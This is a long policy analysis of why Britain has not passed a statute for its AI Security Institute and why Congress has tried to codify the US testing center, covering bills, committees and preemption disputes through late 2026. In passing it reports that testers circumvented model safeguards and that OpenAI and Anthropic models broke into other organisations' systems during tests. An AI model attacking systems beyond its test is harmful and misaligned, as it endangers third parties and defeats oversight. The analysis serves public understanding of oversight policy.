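An institute can tell the public most of what it needs to know about a model's safeguards without revealing how testers got around them. The Trends Report of December 2025 disclosed that testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards and several hours for a later generation. Readers can judge the progress from those figures, which tell an attacker almost nothing. An act could require the institute to publish such summaries after giving developers a fixed period for repairs, as Google's Project Zero does.

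Drafters also have to decide in advance who may see the full version. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials tried to set up a way to share the details only with scientists who needed them, but could not do it in time. The following spring the board dropped its objection to revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full. An institute with a statutory list of permitted recipients could send the details of a flaw to a hospital's security team the same day.

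Delaying disclosure of a flaw works badly for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can exploit the flaw for as long as those copies exist, so waiting 90 days mainly leaves potential victims uninformed. For these models, an act should require a quick public warning that describes what the model can do and withholds only the prompts that make it do so.

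## Why Britain promised a statute and has not passed one

In January 2025 the British government promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing. By early December 2026 it had not published a bill to do so, and ministers asked about the plan had usually described a different policy. MPs, peers and campaigners had proposed several AI laws, but most would leave the institute's legal status unchanged.

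### From a manifesto to a written promise

The Conservative government that founded the institute wanted to legislate only as a last resort. According to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the government would introduce a law if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, it was not confident that companies would carry out their voluntary measures, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

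In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would replace the companies' voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code and make them share their test results. The party's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" but did not mention the institute's legal status. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of about 40 bills did not include one on AI.

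Kyle, by then technology secretary, expanded the plan to include turning the institute into an arm's-length body. According to eWeek, he told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies that the bill would focus on large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. In November 2024 he said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding.

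An arm's-length body, meaning a public body that works at some distance from ministers, does not always need an act of Parliament. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency has its own chief executive and accounts but is legally part of the Department for Transport. Kyle could have given the institute the same status by an administrative decision. He needed Parliament only to make it a separate legal body or to bind the companies.

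The government promised in writing to place the institute on a statutory footing in its reply to a report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* and Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* both give this account. The consultation is not known to have appeared.

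The promised statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. The binding rules were for the companies, and neither account mentions a power for the institute to enforce them. Ministers could therefore have kept their promise about the institute by passing an act that left it as dependent on the companies' voluntary cooperation as before.

### How the promise faded

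The bill fell behind schedule almost at once. In February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute and narrowed its work, Labour sources told the Guardian that the bill, which they had expected before Christmas, would not appear before the summer. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament.

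An MP asked the following month whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 18 July (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). She wrote that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, but she did not mention the institute.

In October a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied on the 28th that the institute was committed to rigorous research into the most serious risks, and that existing regulators should deal with most systems. Neither minister withdrew or repeated the January promise, and by then Kyle had moved to another department.

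Ministers soon defended the voluntary arrangement as a policy in its own right. In January 2026 one told the House of Lords that working closely with AI companies had let the institute test more than 30 models, and said "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). A new session of Parliament opened in May without an AI bill. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where the bill was. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75 per cent of its AI action plan, according to Westminster Brief.

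In the same session, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal. He also cited the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers extend rules on illegal content to chatbots not previously covered. The Grok case supports regulating products more strongly than it supports giving the institute a statute, because the institute concentrates on other dangers.

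Some calls for legislation that use the same phrase have little to do with the institute. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer called for principles including transparency, inclusion and accountability to be put "on a statutory footing". Such an act would guide regulators and companies, and could pass without mentioning an AI safety institute.

### Burnham's first months

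When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Ministers softened their position on legislation slightly in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Narayan told Reuters that "of course, we will look at" regulation to force testing before release if it became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

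This was close to the Conservative test of early 2024, under which a law would follow if voluntary measures failed. Narayan also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within weeks, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but ministers did not announce that the condition for legislating had been met.

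The government also reorganised the departments around the institute. By November the Commons had a committee to examine a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but on the last day of that month the AI Security Institute's website still listed the institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Whichever department it ends up in, ministers can move it without asking Parliament.

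### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development and use of AI systems able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for life, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

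ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not mention the institute. It would give its powers to the home secretary, who could send an inspector into an AI developer's premises. Under clause 25, the inspector could demand access to any AI system there, have experts test it and forbid the company to watch or record the tests. Refusing without a reasonable excuse would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

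The home secretary could appoint the institute's scientists as those experts, since anybody suitable would be eligible. Clause 31 would also let the home secretary hand enforcement work to a "public authority". The institute might need to be a separate legal entity to qualify, and the bill would not make it one. Working under the bill could make the institute less open, because the home secretary could publish only high-level conclusions from such tests.

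The bill would do little about the models the institute has had most trouble getting access to. Its offences cover an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom, although the person directing it can be abroad. A company that trained and ran a model in California and refused to show it to a British inspector would probably commit no offence. However, the bill would make it a crime to use AI systems in Britain to do much of the work of building better ones, which goes far beyond anything ministers had promised in 2025.

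*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill because it did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. A legal commentary on Mondaq gave 13 November as the date of the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, and described the bill as unlikely to get much further. The bill is not known to have had that debate or passed that stage. Bills from individual MPs compete for a few Fridays a year, and if time runs out before a debate, a single MP can block a bill by calling out "object".

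### Two committees ask for a regulator

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, which made a separate proposal on 14 September. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong penalties. The committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, which are quite different from the institute's work on weapons and hacking.

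Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's analysis, that the new regulator could test systems before they went on the market and withdraw risky ones. The institute would then no longer be the only public body in Britain testing models before release, and Parliament would have to decide how to divide the work between them. Ludlam and her colleagues doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry. Britain already has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and several of them warned the committee in February that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*).

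The government was due to reply by 14 November and is not known to have accepted either the bill or the regulator. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported that Sobel accused ministers of lacking urgency and taking a wait-and-see approach.

The proposal that most closely addresses the institute's own problems came on 18 November from Liam Byrne's committee, now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on which Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats. The committee had opened its inquiry a month earlier by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from the companies and the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the absence of a legal power to see models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does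 not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a statutory regulator "distinct from AISI", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service. But the statute would be for the regulator, so Parliament could pass such a bill and still leave the institute as a unit that ministers may close.

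### What the government offered instead

Ministers have put most of their legislative effort into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. It tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extends them to data centres, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Peers proposed amendments that would let a minister order an AI system or data centre to be shut down as a last resort. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected this "kill switch", telling BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

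In his speech of 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would explore changing the cyber bill and the rules around it to cover AI systems that escape human control, and would look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Nuala Polo, public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the companies whose models caused it.

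Burnham took a stronger tone on 30 November, when he told MPs about the institute's letter of the day before, but none of his announcements gave the institute a statute. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that AI safety would lead the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The institute would publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. His one new commitment on legislation was an amendment to the cyber bill that would only require a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services, according to 10 Downing Street.

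| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Would it change the institute's legal status? |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle's bill, 2024–25 | Never published | Yes, by putting the institute into law |
| Sobel's superintelligence bill | No government support; not known to have passed second reading | No, though its staff could carry out inspections |
| Joint Committee's AI bill and regulator | Recommendation | Not by creating the regulator, which would be a new body |
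| Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Recommendation | Not by creating the regulator, which would be separate |
| Lords "kill switch" amendments | Rejected by the government | No |
| October plans for the cyber bill | Under consideration | No |
| Cabinet committee and G20 plans | Announced | No |

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Ministers gave only some of the usual arguments for a statute. Kyle presented the arm's-length body as a way to make the institute more independent, and the written promise was about strengthening its work with developers. He wanted binding commitments from companies, but ministers are not known to have asked for the institute to have a power of access. They are also not known to have argued that an act would make it harder for a successor to close the institute.

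The government's most frequent reason for not legislating is that AI should be regulated where it is used. A health regulator understands what can go wrong with a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator would. But this can't explain why the government changed its mind, because it already held this view in January 2025, when it promised more support for existing regulators and a law for frontier developers in the same document. The argument also has little to do with pre-deployment testing, because regulators can't supervise how a model is used before anyone outside the company has used it.

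The other stated reason is economic growth. Clark's answer of July 2025 began with the benefits of AI to the economy, and ministers have presented light regulation as a way to attract investment. Growth is a reasonable objection to rules that might delay a product or drive a company away. But a short act that named the institute and protected its director would not burden any developer, so growth explains the lack of rules for companies much better than the lack of a statute for the institute.

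Commentators suspect that ministers also wanted to please Washington. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. eWeek connected the institute's change of name that month with Britain's refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president had attacked "excessive regulation". The government denied that the United States had influenced its decision in Paris, and no minister is known to have cited American objections as a reason for postponing the bill. The timing makes the suspicion plausible, but the evidence is limited to unnamed sources and inference. The autumn dispute over access to American models may have given ministers a new reason for caution, but it can't have caused the original delay, since the bill was already well over a year late.

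Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation. The next King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, according to Mondaq's commentary, so the Commons committee's bill could be a year away even if ministers accept it. But governments can introduce a bill in the middle of a session, and this one found time to legislate on chatbots in a crime bill. The act that founded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency took almost a year, from March 2021 to February 2022, so a government that started work on a similar act in January 2025 could have finished it by now.

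The institute's statute most likely stalled because it was a small, fairly uncontroversial part of a bill whose other parts were large and controversial. Binding rules for American companies were awkward for trade and diplomacy, and the plan to add copyright brought in a dispute between technology companies and artists that had already delayed a data bill in 2025. Nobody separated the institute's clauses from the rest of the bill. No minister has confirmed this explanation, but it would explain why the government kept praising the institute and raising its budget while saying less and less about its legal position.

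### What each side would do with the institute

Supporters of a statute disagree about what the institute should become. In a briefing for politicians, ControlAI proposed making it an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards, and argued that the government had already promised to turn it from an advisory body into a statutory one. This overstates the promise, which was about voluntary collaboration. ControlAI's draft bill then gave the enforcement powers to the home secretary, so the group evidently accepts that someone other than the institute could enforce the standards.

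The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes an independent technical body that would improve testing methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers, and it argues that the AI safety institute should not become a regulator. This is the closest of these proposals to what Kyle described in 2024, and it would be the easiest to pass without a dispute with the companies. However, it would not have given the AI safety institute access to a model that a company refused to share.

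The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Commons committee want a separate regulator alongside the AI safety institute. This would keep the institute's testers out of enforcement, but it would require the larger, more contentious bill that ministers have avoided since 2025.

The present arrangement also has defenders outside government. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the October plans and warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Mint's column *AI oversight* recommends the institute to American companies as an outside evaluator because it has a record of testing the latest models, no commercial conflict of interest and some distance from Silicon Valley. It also reports that many of the institute's staff privately want more government intervention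 in AI.

Opponents of a statute can point out that, without one, the institute has a growing budget and had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. They have a weaker answer to the risk that a future minister will value the institute less than Burnham does. A narrow act covering the institute's existence, director and reports would deal with that risk and leave the voluntary agreements in place. Ministers have not publicly explained what they would lose by passing one.

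## Why Congress has tried to codify the US center

Members of Congress have been trying to write the US center into law since 2024 and have got further than British ministers, who never published a bill. Committees in both chambers have approved such a bill, one of them unanimously. But by early December 2026 neither chamber was known to have passed one, and the main House bill on frontier AI no longer included the center.

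### Two years of bills

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill that September. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors had to start again with a new bill and new committee votes.

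The senators took more than a year to reintroduce the act. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn did so on 26 February 2026. Much of the act has little to do with the center. It would also fund prize competitions, require federal science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets, and order a review of federal rules that may be holding AI back. These additions give more senators a reason to vote for the bill, but they also give senators more provisions to disagree about.

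On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for public comment that they had not yet introduced. It would have changed the center far more than the Senate bill would. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the draft would move the center out of NIST and give it a "quasi-regulatory role". Developers would report serious safety incidents to the center's director, who would also license the private auditors that check the largest companies, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The center could charge fees to both the auditors and the large developers, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office.

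Three weeks later, on 25 June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a much milder bill, H.R. 9363, also sponsored by Obernolte. It would keep the center inside NIST and merely allow the Commerce Secretary to study moving it. The approved text denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also bars federal, state and local governments from using what a company gives the center to regulate the related activity. Those two clauses gave companies little reason to oppose the bill, which probably helped make the vote unanimous.

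Obernolte backed both versions partly because of how the House divides work among its committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft was split up because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. By 17 September, eleven of the resulting bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

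The delay was partly a choice. House leaders can bring an uncontroversial bill to the floor under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the codification bill's unanimous committee vote suggests it could have reached that threshold. But Roll Call reported that Obernolte had put off settling the center's budget until the bill was ready for "some floor action". In September, he hoped to recombine the pieces for a single vote in December.

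### The case for continuity

Obernolte's best-known argument is that each new administration should not have to build a new agency. He gave a more practical reason at the same hearing in January 2026, telling the House committee that the center's evaluations are "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk. Sectoral regulators are agencies that each oversee one industry. If the medical device regulator, for example, based its approvals on the center's tests, it would need those tests to continue after the next election.

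This is the stronger argument, because the Trump administration kept the existing agency and changed its priorities rather than building a new one. That change would have troubled a regulator that relied on the agency's tests.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the hearing that codification was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". But he supported it on the understanding that the center would concentrate on standards, while Obernolte was talking about evaluations. The administration later stopped the center from publishing its assessments. It is not known to have withdrawn its support for codification, but it has not publicly pressed Congress to complete it either.

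The House texts also fit the continuity argument badly, because their provisions on the center would expire. The June draft applied a three-year sunset to all of them, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Had Congress passed it in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have run out in December 2029, within the first year of the next president's term, when a new administration is most likely to want to start afresh. The five-year sunset in the committee's bill would have fallen later in that term. The Senate bill makes the center permanent, so it serves Obernolte's purpose better than his own texts do.

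The Senate sponsors rely more on competition with other countries. Cantwell said that voluntary standards and testing would keep the United States ahead for decades, and Young wanted AI developed "in a manner that reflects American values". A permanent center would help, since standards bodies work slowly and other governments need to know whom they will be dealing with in three years. But this argument only supports having a standards office, which would not need to test dangerous models.

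### What AI companies have asked for

As early as October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. The institute had no power over the companies, so they risked little by making the request.

By 2026 companies were asking mainly about rules and who would apply them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit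 outside evaluators. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could try to block a dangerous model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, since it lost all its customers for two models in June because of an order that no judge had reviewed. The rule would also protect its competitors, but it would delay action against a dangerous model, because even a fast court takes longer than an official signing an order. Baker Botts's account of the bill does not mention the center.

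On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline with tougher terms. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that AI too powerful to control should be banned. Either policy would need a government body able to judge what a model can do. The center has that expertise, but neither policy requires the center to fill the role.

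### Codification in exchange for preemption

Supporters of federal preemption, which would displace state AI laws, had failed twice before June 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defense bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Both measures would have taken power from the states without giving their supporters much in return.

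The June draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would face federal safety duties and audits twice a year, and the center would get a legal basis, more money and the job of running the system. The audits and the preemption of state law would expire together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

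The sponsors wanted a single standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", MeriTalk reported. The concern is reasonable for laws on model development, because a company trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a separate one for California. It is weaker for laws that only require a company to publish information, since one document can usually satisfy several of them.

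The sponsors also tried to reassure the states. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says state attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and enforce the rules themselves, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A president who didn't want a company punished could therefore take over the case and pursue it weakly.

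Unions rejected the exchange on principle. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation but that any attempt "to tie the hands of states" was unacceptable. Unions have won protections in state legislatures that they could not get from Congress, and a ban on state laws about model development might later be extended to laws about the workplace.

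Safety groups were more divided over whether the draft conceded too much on preemption or whether preemption should not be traded at all. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the states' existing minimum into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which implies that he might accept a stronger one.

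Events at the center in 2026 strengthen these objections. States would have given up their own laws for a federal system run by an office whose reports the White House could stop and whose director it could replace. Codifying the center as the draft proposed would not have prevented either, because the Commerce Secretary would still have chosen the director. An act that also protected the center's right to publish would have given states a better reason to trust the center.

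### The FRONTIER Act leaves the center out

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill gives the powers that the draft had assigned to the center's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the center. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the new under secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

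The under secretary would license the private auditors, receive incident reports and write the detailed rules. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. An auditor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

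No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to repeat its June action against Anthropic, which it took without giving public reasons or an easy way to challenge the action in court. The limit might not have prevented a repeat, because the department could have cited another security concern and used export controls again.

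The center could still be useful to this system without a formal role in it, because the under secretary will need people who can judge the quality of private auditors' tests, and the center employs some of the few officials who can. But the summary includes no requirement that the under secretary consult them. A Commerce Secretary who found the center's advice inconvenient could let the new office hire its own experts and limit the center to writing standards.

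The bill also narrowed preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, but could still pass laws on other aspects of development. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less supportive. Trahan's summary does not mention the draft's three-year limit on preemption, so the narrower ban may no longer expire.

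Splitting the draft let House members vote to codify the center through H.R. 9363 without also voting to preempt state law. Under Obernolte's plan to recombine the bills in December, members who objected to preemption would again have had to vote against the center.

### The rival homes for federal power

Other members of Congress want to give power over frontier AI to a different department, or to a new one.

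| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What they could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The center, moved out of NIST | License auditors and receive incident reports | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new under secretary, and the Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Write rules, license auditors, suspend a model | In committee |
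| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce a pause and a ban | In committee |
| National AI Charter Act | A new National AI Charter Authority | License smaller AI companies and manage federal testing | Framework, not introduced |

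Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

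Homeland Security already helps hospitals, power companies and other essential services deal with cyberattacks, so it would be a natural place to report an AI system that was attacking them. It has much less experience testing frontier models. The duty to consult the Commerce Department could involve the center, but it could also be met by contacting only the secretary's office.

The bill also has a serious gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

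Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed the new department in September. Their bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches. Vacancies usually leave an agency unable to regulate, but under this bill they would extend the pause. A president who opposed the pause would have a strong reason to fill the posts quickly, while senators who supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

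A new department would take years to build and would compete with the center for the same few specialists. The simplest solution would be to transfer the center's staff to the department. Codifying the center inside NIST would then have been a temporary measure, but an act that defined the center's tasks and protected its test data would make the transfer more orderly.

The National AI Charter Act, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-Washington), overlaps most directly with the center's work. It would create a new authority to manage federal testing and would require high-risk systems to get approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

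### The outlines of 19 November

On 19 November two groups in the House published outlines of tougher legislation. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal rules. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would also require audits and disclosure from companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

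He is not known to have explained his hesitation, but it is easy to understand. Under a federal minimum, a company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so it would lose most of what preemption had offered it. Trahan's change addresses Carson's objection by giving up the single standard that attracted industry and many Republicans to the bargain.

Published accounts of Trahan's revision mention no role for the center. The July version had none, and the revision appears to change the rules on states and audits but not the office in charge. The under secretary would keep the powers unless the new text reassigns them.

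Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day. They too want a federal minimum that states can exceed, along with compulsory safety plans, incident reports and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not name the agency that would hold the emergency power or mention the center. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments, so they could later give the center a role.

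Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had used the name SAFE AI Act in July for a different proposal, which would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's proposal as part of a wider framework. Among recent Democratic plans, his is the closest to the center's current work, because the center is NIST's office for testing frontier models.

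### What can still pass before January

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the codification bills have not become law by then, the House committee's unanimous vote will lapse, as the Senate committee's 2024 vote did. A second attempt should need less work, because the text, the arguments and most of the supporters will still be there. But a new committee can reopen any issue, including the budget, which Obernolte left unsettled.

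Sponsors who run out of time often try to attach their bill to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the House bill would amend to codify the center, became law this way. A short, unopposed bill about a small office would be a good candidate for this approach.

By 1 December, no one appeared to have got the center into this year's defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that the AI negotiations concerned limits on selling advanced chips to China, which House leaders of both parties supported. Lieu also wanted his kill switch passed before January. The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the November hearing Obernolte had hoped for is not known to have taken place.

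### After the midterm elections

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing. Cantwell, the lead sponsor of the Senate codification bill, is already the senior Democrat on the committee that handles it, and a party that wins a majority usually makes its senior member the chair. House Democrats have elected Lieu, who rejects a federal maximum on state rules, to the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. Obernolte will be in the minority and will need a Democrat's help to advance any of his bills.

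Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a law, including at least four in the Senate to reach the usual 60. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted.

The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Standard reports that one of Trump's executive orders rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models. The Sanders and Jayapal proposals would conflict with that policy, and the federal minimum in the November outlines would deny the administration the preemption it has sought. A bill that only codified the center would conflict with neither the licensing policy nor the preemption goal, and Kratsios endorsed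 the idea in January. Trump would find such a bill harder to accept if Democrats added a protected director or a duty to publish.

Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for AI legislation but consider its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their vote, which gives the majorities a reason to act. That pressure could help the center or lead Congress to focus on other AI legislation, because a new legal basis for an office in NIST is unlikely to satisfy voters worried about superintelligence or their electricity bills.

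The committees may also obstruct one another again. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Without such a panel, a broad AI bill would face the same division among committees that broke up the June draft, while a bill about the center alone could go through the Science Committee as it did before.
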